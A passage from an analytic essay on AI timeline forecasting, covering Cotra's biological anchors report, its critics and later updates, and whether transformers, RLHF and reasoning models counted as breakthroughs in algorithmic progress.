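- **A human lifetime.** A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the 10⁹ seconds or so of childhood and youth performs 10²⁴ FLOP. This is only a few times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which was nothing like an adult human. People may get a large head start from evolution, or their brains may simply learn more efficiently. Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher than the raw count.
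- **Evolution.** Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. If about 10²⁰ of them were alive at any time and each performed 10⁵ FLOP per second, they performed 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. The calculation treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because the others are too few to matter.
- **The genome.** Human DNA contains information equivalent to about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Evolution searched for compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might be able to search for something similarly compact. Alexander found this the strangest of the anchors. A Japanese plant has a genome 50 times as large as ours, and much of our own has little to do with intelligence.

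Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. She also estimated how quickly algorithmic progress would reduce the compute requirement and how far the requirement could fall.

| Anchor | Weight | Median compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
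| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the other 10% allows for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly objected to this way of combining the anchors, which he called "ecumenical". *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* discusses the alternative of treating the estimates as measurements of a single quantity and giving more weight to the precise ones. If two anchors are centred on 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, Cotra's method keeps both, so the result covers the whole range. The alternative gives a fairly narrow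 distribution around 10³⁵, a value that neither anchor makes likely. Combining estimates this way would make sense for two thermometers in the same room. But the anchors are rival theories of what determines the requirement, so Cotra's method seems better here, although it gives some weight to theories that may be badly wrong.

The Chinchilla result later undermined one part of the calculation. Cotra had assumed, largely because of Kaplan and colleagues' results, that the number of data points grows with model size *N* as *N*^0.8 rather than in proportion to it. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 10¹⁵ parameters would need 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens, about 900 times Cotra's median estimate.

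A commenter on the *Two-year update* drew the opposite conclusion. An animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in more each second, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get. An artificial network much smaller than a brain might then match its performance by training on more text. Another commenter replied that learning quickly from little data is most of what we mean by intelligence, so the smaller network would not really be equivalent. The forecast depends heavily on treating the size of the brain as the target.

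### Effective compute

To get from a requirement to a date, Cotra needed to compare training runs that use different algorithms. Forecasters now usually do this with effective compute, measured relative to the algorithms of a base year:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. Cotra equivalently counted only physical compute and lowered the amount required as methods improved. The chance that someone can afford transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution of compute requirements that falls below the largest affordable run.

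In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. A training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, many times the output of the world economy. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years. The price had recently been falling more slowly, but she thought new chips would restore the older trend. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of national income.

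Under these assumptions, the price of computation halves eight times by 2040, so a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Spending reaches about $180 billion, which buys a training run of 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Algorithmic progress cuts the short-horizon requirement to about 10²⁹ FLOP, so the run is nearly 50 times larger than necessary. The medium-horizon requirement is still 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, six or seven times larger than the run, and the long-horizon requirement is more than 20,000 times larger than the run. This calculation uses only the middle value for each anchor, whereas Cotra used a wide distribution around each.

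Cotra's full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are strictly the chances that somebody can afford the training run, but a summary in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* suggests reading them roughly as the chances that transformative AI will have arrived by those dates.

Alexander was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, close to forecasts made by other methods. The median forecast on the website Metaculus was 2052, and a survey of 352 AI experts had a median of 2062 for machines that outperform people at all tasks. But much of the agreement among the anchors results from exponential growth. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, making the requirement a million times larger delays the date by only 11 years.

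### A steady rate, a sudden breakthrough and a revised date

Cotra treated most new ideas as part of a steady rate of improvement. Her main evidence was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They retrained six networks released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months.

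Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would be slower for transformative AI than for image recognition, because image recognition researchers could measure their progress directly, while nobody had a transformative model to test improvements on. Such a model might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement. In a passage Alexander reprints in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra admitted that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her other three inputs and expected many readers to change her numbers.

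She also considered a breakthrough that would turn an impossible training run into a feasible one. This is close to what McCarthy was waiting for, and it would matter most in the 10% of cases where every anchor is too low. In the other 90%, her forecast does not depend on any particular discovery. Someone who thinks AGI needs a missing idea can use the same model, but would have to move most of the weight from the anchors to the case where they are all too low, and would then learn very little from the rest of the calculation.

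In 2022, Cotra published a personal forecast that moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Progress had been faster than she expected, and she thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough. Part of the shift also came from her lowering the bar for what counts as transformative.

One reader calculated that if transformative AI had not arrived by 2036, the new figures implied a 23% chance of it arriving in the next four years (15% out of the remaining 65%). The reader thought this was high. The estimate reflects a belief that the years of rapidly growing spending are unusually promising, because companies can raise a small budget tenfold much more easily than a large one.

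### Why count a brain's operations?

Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher, attacked the method in December 2021. He thought we can learn almost nothing from the resources biology uses about what an unknown algorithm will need. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody in 1950 could have used that to work out how much electricity an AI would consume. He thought an estimate based on the brain's operations would also require knowing how the machine will work, even though operations seem more relevant than watts.

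Yudkowsky also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete. Scene Wiki's *Bio Anchors*, an archive page on Alexander's 2022 essay, reproduces part of an imaginary dialogue in which he argues this point with Open Philanthropy. If algorithms have become about 50 times as efficient since some date before deep learning, then the techniques of that date, given 50 times the computing power, should be able to match any achievement of 2021. He thought they obviously could not.

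A defender can reply that every discovery is an efficiency gain of some kind. Scene Wiki's *Moore’s Law* gives Alexander's version of this argument. In principle, a computer could play perfect Go by searching every possible sequence of moves, so a better Go program only reduces the computing needed for something already possible. But the search would take far more computing than exists in the world, and a requirement that halves every two or three years does not describe such a large saving well. Alexander seems to have noticed this problem himself, since he added a Victorian scientist who claims that people can already reach space by standing a very long ship on its end and climbing it.

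The comments on Yudkowsky's essay include a better defence. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether a program like ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, answered that each algorithm gains much from extra computing only within a certain range, and that new algorithms extend the range. At small scales the old and new ones perform about equally well, so the old ones look hopeless only on modern hardware. If researchers keep finding the next algorithm soon after the computing for it becomes available, overall performance can follow a fairly smooth curve even though no single method does.

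Kosoy thought it suspicious that one smooth curve should connect very different algorithms. She also pointed out that Xu's model doesn't support Cotra's main anchors, which assume that the methods of 2020 would keep improving as models grew to the size of a brain. On Xu's view, those methods might well stop improving long before that, and their replacements could need a very different amount of compute. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer, because someone can accept that compute matters and still not know how much is needed.

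Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on compute in the same comments. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he thought compute probably explained more of the progress. Kosoy replied that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year. Shulman's argument is a good reason to track compute closely, but forecasters can't use it to work out how much compute advanced AI would require.

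### Bounds on the date

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, accepted most of the criticisms but still found the report useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that Cotra proceeds as if developers will build transformative AI in one huge run of trial and error and computing power were the only obstacle. He was almost certain developers would not build it that way, and thought other obstacles would probably matter too. He expected many narrower systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general, helped by new designs as well as larger runs.

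In his view, the report mainly shows which probabilities are hard to defend:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 enough compute will be affordable for very large training runs, even on tasks where a single attempt takes a huge amount of computing. Anyone who gives transformative AI less than a 25% chance of arriving by then has to explain what besides compute would delay it for 40 years. This is an argument against very late dates, and a breakthrough would strengthen it by lowering the cost of building AI.

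The same reasoning is weaker against early dates. Karnofsky resisted putting the probability of advanced AI by 2036 above 50%, partly because long-horizon training would still be unaffordable then, and partly because he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm within 15 years. Yudkowsky expected people to look hard for a new paradigm because the existing approach seemed so expensive. He thought AI would probably arrive before 2050, whether deep learning succeeded early or something replaced it.

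Supporters disagreed about what kind of model Cotra had built. One commenter on the *Draft report on AI timelines* compared it to a real climate model and thought everyone should derive their timelines from some version of it. For example, someone who believes that data is the bottleneck could enter a higher requirement and a different rate of decline. Karnofsky rejected the comparison because climate models try to include every major influence on temperature, while Cotra left out influences on AI that were almost certain to matter. The commenter is right that the framework can accommodate nearly any view, but this flexibility means it rules out very little on its own.

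### Which inputs matter?

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the elaborate model's conclusions depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper for enough decades, even the evolution anchor becomes affordable. He also complained that Cotra had focused on the wrong things, since her forecast of algorithmic progress rested largely on one paper about image recognition.

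In 2022, Alexander changed several inputs at once. He moved weight from the medium-horizon and genome anchors to the human lifetime and evolution anchors, cut maximum spending from 1% of national income to 0.1%, slowed economic growth and the fall in computing prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The faster algorithms partly offset the slower hardware progress and lower spending, so the small shift does not establish that the model is robust or show how much each input mattered.

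Growth rates can matter more than the size of the requirement, as in the toy forecast in the first section. Suppose transformative AI requires 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run of 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait is about 22 years. Making the requirement 1,000 times smaller shortens the wait by about five years, while raising the growth rate to 10.7-fold a year shortens it by about ten.

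Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra used wide distributions for the compute requirement but single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. This made her model overconfident about the inputs that most affected its dates. He also expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed.

### Crox's check of the inputs

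In February 2025, John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* compared forecasts of these inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. It examined Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's framework to include AI's contribution to its own development. The model's target was full economic automation, meaning AI that could do any task people were paid to do in 2020 at a competitive cost, given up to a year to build the necessary tools.

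In Davidson's original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch's data suggested about 12-fold, from a four- to fivefold increase in physical compute and a threefold gain from algorithms. Changing only these inputs moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox also lowered the effective compute requirement. He guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research, and estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Because Crox started from 2.5%, he needed an increase of only about 200,000 times, which brought the requirement to 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with Davidson's original 10³⁶. This change alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028, and after considering slower and faster scenarios,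 Crox gave an average of 2030.

The lower requirement is much less certain than the growth rates. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% figure was hard to ground in data. He cited tests by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, in which models from late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers who had four hours for the same problems. But doing well on short, clearly defined problems does not show what share of a researcher's job a model could take over. In Crox's conservative scenario, the starting point is 1% and full automation takes a 100-million-fold increase, which returns the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP.

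His forecasts have the advantage of being testable soon. In the central scenario, AI could automate about 20% of AI research by the end of 2026 and about half by the end of 2027. In the aggressive scenario, AI automates all tasks by the end of 2026.

### Alexander's 2026 review

Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in 2026 and concluded that she had been right about most of the difficult questions. Progress had come largely from more computing power, and effective compute had proved a useful way to measure it. But he thought her forecast of the 2050s was about 20 years too late, mainly because she had underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected about 30% a year, whereas Epoch's data suggested 200% a year, or a threefold gain.

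Cotra forecast spending well. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, and Epoch estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that year, cost about $400 million to train. But nobody has built transformative AI yet, so Alexander could measure the error in her median only against what forecasters believed in 2026, and they could be wrong too.

His growth figures differ from those in Crox's original, although he relied on Crox's work:

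| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Years to close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's settings, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch's data, according to Alexander | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | Epoch's data, according to Crox | 11 | 2031 |

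Measured on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in growth by Alexander's figures, but only a little over half by Crox's. Crox's share is lower because Davidson's settings also had physical compute growing far too slowly. Alexander also wrote that Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model. Those numbers alone gave a date of late 2034, and the rest of the change came from the lower requirement.

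Hernandez and Brown's data imply that efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year, which Cotra's adjustments reduced to about 1.3-fold. Even the unadjusted rate was well below threefold. Alexander's explanation for the low rate is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the large savings. Progress on the hardest tasks of the day can be much faster.

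Raising the rate of algorithmic progress would not have been enough in Cotra's model, because she also limited the total gain. The limit for the medium-horizon anchor was 1,000-fold, which algorithms would have reached in 2026 if they improved threefold each year. Correcting only the rate shortens the 22-year wait to about 20 years with the limit, or about 13 without it. Alexander did not discuss the limit, but his claim that correcting one input would nearly have fixed the forecast depends on removing it.

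### Has the paradigm changed?

Alexander wrote that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had not happened by 2026. He acknowledged one break in the trend around 2024, when developers began to get large gains by letting models compute more before answering. He considered it too small to count, and noted that it affected something Cotra had not measured. Crox, writing a year earlier, had called the same development a "new paradigm" that might make algorithms improve tenfold a year or more.

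The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new paradigm. Alexander is right that none has appeared if a new paradigm has to replace large neural networks or make past trends in compute irrelevant. But he is probably wrong if the term also covers a new way of training and using a network that produces gains earlier scaling curves did not predict. Cotra's model left out the compute used to run a trained model, but this doesn't support his view, because a shift could occur there without disturbing any of the trends she tracked.

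Alexander also concluded from METR's results that Cotra's anchor based on a horizon of seconds was ruled out, since models were already handling tasks that take people hours. But METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a finished model can complete at a stated success rate, while Cotra's horizon describes training. A language model gets feedback on every token it predicts, which is a very short horizon by her definition, and it may still learn to complete a task that takes a person all day.

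If models trained on short horizons can do long tasks, that is evidence for the anchors in Cotra's report that require less training compute, the opposite of what Alexander inferred. Reinforcement learning complicates this, because a developer who rewards a model only at the end of a long programming task is training it on a longer horizon. METR's measurements cannot distinguish whether a model's ability to do long tasks came from short-horizon or long-horizon training, because they record the length of the tasks it can complete and not how much experience it needed for each piece of feedback.

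## Whether transformers, human feedback and step-by-step reasoning were breakthroughs

Crox and Alexander disagreed about whether the reasoning models of 2024 were a new paradigm. Forecasters have to decide how to classify such changes, because language models have gained from several since 2017. If the changes were breakthroughs, progress depended on occasional new ideas even during the years of scaling, and AGI may need more that nobody has had yet. If they were engineering, a forecaster can include them in a yearly rate of improvement and multiply it by the growth in compute, as Cotra did.

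There is no agreed definition of a breakthrough, but it helps in judging an idea to know whether a trend changed when it arrived, how much extra compute would have produced the same gain without it, and whether it works only at large scale. If it works only at large scale, the gain is partly due to growth in compute, and a steady yearly rate describes it poorly.

### The transformer

Before 2017, many leading language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. A transformer can draw directly on every earlier token when it processes each new one, using learned weights to determine which ones matter. It can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits modern chips. Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and tested it on translation.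 On a standard English–German test, their larger model beat the best earlier systems by more than two points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. It used less than a third as much training compute as the strongest of those systems.

In Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to measure the combined effect of the new algorithms. They fitted a scaling law that included the year of publication to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which comes to a 22,000-fold gain. They also found that growth in compute had mattered more than these better algorithms.

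Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that figure to specific ideas. They ran ablations on a small modern transformer, swapping one component at a time for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, such as better data, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

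Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared the two designs at different scales. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. The reason is that its loss falls faster as compute *C* grows. If the avoidable loss is *aC*^(−α) for the LSTM and *bC*^(−β) for the transformer, with β larger than α, the compute saved by switching is

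*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β),

which increases with *C*. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply an exponent of roughly 0.35, so a tenfold larger budget makes the advantage about 2.2 times as large.

Extending their curves to the budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better balance of model size and training text after Chinchilla a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total. This is evidence against the view of Genewein and colleagues, who had attributed algorithmic progress largely to many small improvements.

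The extrapolation is long, though, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the curves start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a millionth of the 2023 budget. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, so better tuning might also narrow the gap.

If the result holds, the transformer looks like a breakthrough that led to a steady trend, because its advantage kept growing with compute budgets without any further idea. That is a problem for forecasters who multiply compute growth by a separate rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose compute grows 4.1-fold a year and the transformer's advantage grows 63% a year with it. If spending then levels off and compute grows only 1.5-fold a year through better hardware, a forecaster who keeps the 63% expects effective compute to grow a thousandfold in under eight years. If the advantage depends on compute as in the formula,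 that growth takes nearly 13 years.

### Human feedback and worked steps

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare different answers that a model gives to the same request. Developers train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the language model so its answers score well with that network. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used this method on GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. On requests from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

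By that measure, RLHF was worth an enormous amount of compute, and for the largest version it took less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used for pre-training. But the raters judged how well the answers served the user. A model can learn to give more useful answers without learning new facts, so it might gain almost nothing on a test of knowledge. RLHF also worked on small models, so it did not depend on large budgets. It seems closer to engineering than the transformer does, although it turned language models into products and so probably helped pay for the scaling that followed.

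Chain-of-thought prompting changes no parameters at all. The user puts a few worked examples before the question, and the model imitates them by writing out its own steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Google's PaLM models eight examples, with and without the steps, and then a set of school arithmetic problems:

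| Size of PaLM (parameters) | Solved without steps | Solved with steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The middle-sized model with step-by-step reasoning beat the largest model without it, so on these problems the technique helped more than an eightfold increase in model size. It didn't help the smallest model. Someone who had tried it on the models of 2018 would probably have given up, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may be discarding other ideas now for the same reason. Chain-of-thought prompting was a simple idea that became useful only after developers had built large models, and it is hard to show that dependence in a list of breakthroughs.

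### Training models to reason

Reasoning models learn to produce such steps through reinforcement learning. Developers give a language model problems with answers that a program can check, let it write a long chain of reasoning, and adjust its parameters to make successful chains more likely. OpenAI released the first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in more detail in early 2025. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero started from a pre-trained model and learned from automatic rewards, with no human examples of reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

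The gains from reasoning come partly from training and partly from the extra compute a model uses when it answers. OpenAI's charts for o1, reproduced in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, from the research group Forethought, show the model's score on the AIME math exam rising with both. *Scaling inference* reports that each time the compute used to answer was multiplied by a given factor, the score rose by about the same number of points.

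Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) expressed the gain from reasoning training as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. The researchers fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models. The curve implied that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Estimates from Anthropic's models ranged from one to 100 times, centred on about ten. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training.

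By this test, step-by-step reasoning was a large advance, but it partly replaces spending on training with spending on each answer. Epoch attributed roughly half of the gain in Anthropic's models to longer thinking, which made them write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord gives more of the credit to computation done when the model is used. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all users, but longer thinking adds a cost to every question.

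Rising costs do not prove that Ord is right. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may cost more to run simply because it is doing a job that would also take a person longer. The worrying case for a forecaster is a model whose cost rises as a share of what a person would charge for the same job, because that growth cannot continue indefinitely.

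### A faster trend from 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the acceleration to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, and notes that METR's time horizons also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

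The estimated break, in April 2024, came five months before the first reasoning models were released. Such an estimate can easily be off by a few months, but non-reasoning models also appear to have improved faster after that date. In data that Epoch AI collected in September 2026, the top score among these models rose only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then ten points in the next eleven months. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, but reasoning training probably doesn't explain the whole acceleration.

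Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

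The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models directly because a program can check the answers. Reasoning models also did much better on the ARC puzzles, which test whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, but Epoch found little improvement at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. The trend test supports calling reasoning training a breakthrough for tasks with checkable answers. It can't support that claim for the older techniques, because the index is very uncertain before 2023.

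### Thinking for longer than in training

A model that learned to reason in chains of up to 100,000 tokens may do no better with a million. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026), James Tillman of Forethought distinguishes this case from "compute extrapolation", in which performance keeps improving as the model uses much more compute than it did on almost any task in training. He thinks the first reasoning models showed little compute extrapolation.

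His clearest evidence is an experiment in *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari et al., 2025). The researchers trained one small model to reason in an unbroken chain of up to 24,000 tokens. They trained another to reason in stages, deleting all but the last few thousand tokens before each new stage, so it had to carry forward whatever it still needed. Both models had similar limits on total reasoning length during training. On competition mathematics, the first model's score levelled off at about 30% once its reasoning reached the training limit. The second model's score was still improving at more than four times that limit, and reached about 35%.

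Companies don't publish how much compute they use on each training task, so Tillman has to infer when leading models acquired this ability. He suggests the end of 2025, when developers improved compaction, in which a model summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. He cites Ord's analysis of British government tests, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 needed 370 times as many tokens to gain as much as people do from having ten times as long to work on a problem. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, needed 46 times as many. The error bars are large, and METR found that compaction did not lengthen the time horizon of one OpenAI model advertised for it.

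If Tillman is right, a developer can use a lot of computation on one important problem without first training on many problems that need as much. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, had 0.4 seconds per move in training and about a minute per move in a tournament. Tillman guesses that training it to the same strength without extrapolating from shorter thinking times would have cost 10 to 50 times as much.

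Compaction may therefore count as a separate discovery, but it has not obviously changed the general trend. Epoch's index rose in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year, from September 2024 to June 2026. This may be because most of the benchmarks in the index are too short for extra thinking to matter, or because a steady trend needs a new idea of this size every year or so, but the index can't show which.

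### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

By late 2025, several estimates seemed to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Epoch's halving time of eight months, a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling price of using models. In December 2025, Epoch researchers published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used test scores instead of loss and found a somewhat higher rate, broadly consistent with earlier work. The same month, a researcher at MIRI estimated a rate about 20 times as high in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

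| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given performance at predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gain over LSTMs at the largest budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts transformers compared with LSTMs | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same models compared with ordinary transformers | None |
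| MIRI | Least compute used so far to reach a given benchmark score | 60-fold |

The two lowest rates describe the same models. A mixture-of-experts transformer uses only part of its network for each token, so it needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at any scale. Its advantage over an LSTM, however, grows every year because compute budgets grow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains software progress as a shift in the curve that relates compute to capability. If a new idea also changes the slope of that curve, no single number describes the gain.

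MIRI's figure is high mainly because it measures something different. It tracks how quickly developers match a capability that some model has already reached, using less compute. These later developers can copy published methods and train on text written by stronger models, which nobody can do at the frontier because no stronger model exists yet. The figure is also based on benchmark scores, which post-training can raise without lowering the loss. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* added that newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions or to have been tuned for the tests.

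The same reader thought that reasoning training inflated the result. The author asked how this differed from objecting that later models in an older study were more likely to be transformers, but accepted that longer thinking might make the comparison unfair. They were arguing about whether the yearly rate should include gains from a possible breakthrough.

This choice can shift a forecast by years. Christiano guessed that AGI would need a 10¹⁰-fold increase. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes about 8.5 years with threefold annual algorithmic progress and four with 60-fold. The 60-fold rate is better suited to estimating how soon others will match a new level of capability, and shouldn't be used to estimate when someone will first reach it. Even Ho and colleagues' lower rate may be too high, because efficient methods and large budgets tended to arrive together. Gundlach and colleagues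 cite an argument that correcting for this could reduce the measured gain about tenfold.

### Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling"

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and would grow by another three to six by the end of 2027. He treated RLHF, chain-of-thought prompting and access to tools separately, as "unhobbling", or changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He thought these gains were about as important as those in effective compute but hard to convert into compute. He expected further unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like remote workers, and he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

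This description fits RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting fairly well, since they required little or no additional training and drew on what the model had learned in pre-training. Reasoning training is harder to classify because R1-Zero needed a long period of reinforcement learning to reach its final score. It is not clear that an ability should count as already present if a model needs that much training to use it.

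A more general objection is that Aschenbrenner turned a few discoveries into a trend after they had happened. His list includes techniques because they worked and leaves out those that failed. It is also short. If we treat the four techniques in this section as random arrivals over the seven years from 2017 to 2024, the average gap is 21 months, but with so few events the true average could be anywhere from eight months to six years. Measured growth in compute is much better evidence for a rate.

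Aschenbrenner did name some of the next steps in advance. He argued that models could use only a few hundred tokens of thought effectively and would improve greatly if they learned to use millions, perhaps through a modest amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. He had worked at the company until that spring, so he wasn't predicting as an outsider, but he identified a specific obstacle and a plausible way past it. This prediction is a better test of his method than how well the method fits the years before 2024.

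In the Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander counts the transformer, RLHF and reasoning among the field's landmark discoveries, but he still extrapolates. He estimates the wait for the next one with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will probably last about as long again. In the version he seems to use, the chance that the wait ends within *x* years is *x*/(*x* + *T*). The transformer is nine years old, so this formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three.

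The answer again depends on which advances count as breakthroughs. If reasoning models were as important as the transformer, *T* is two years instead of nine, and the 25% chance falls within eight months. Like Xu, Alexander also expects a new paradigm to continue the existing trend from the point where the old paradigm stops improving, because companies will already have the computing power and untested ideas. If none of those ideas works soon after language models stall, the trend will stop, even if it has been smooth so far.

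## Models of AI research as production

The production function that Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998 is a formula for the rate of research progress. Economists had already published such formulas for technology in general, and in the 2020s forecasters adapted one for AI. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve at a fixed yearly rate. With a production function, forecasters instead calculate the rate from what companies put into research, so they can also calculate how it would change if hiring slowed, chips ran short or AI systems began to do the research.

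### From research input to discoveries

The usual formula comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *A*^(1−β) · *R*^λ

- *A* is software efficiency. If it doubles, developers need half as much training compute for the same performance.
- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* is rising.
- *R* is research input, the combined effort of researchers and the computers they use for experiments.
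- *θ* is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
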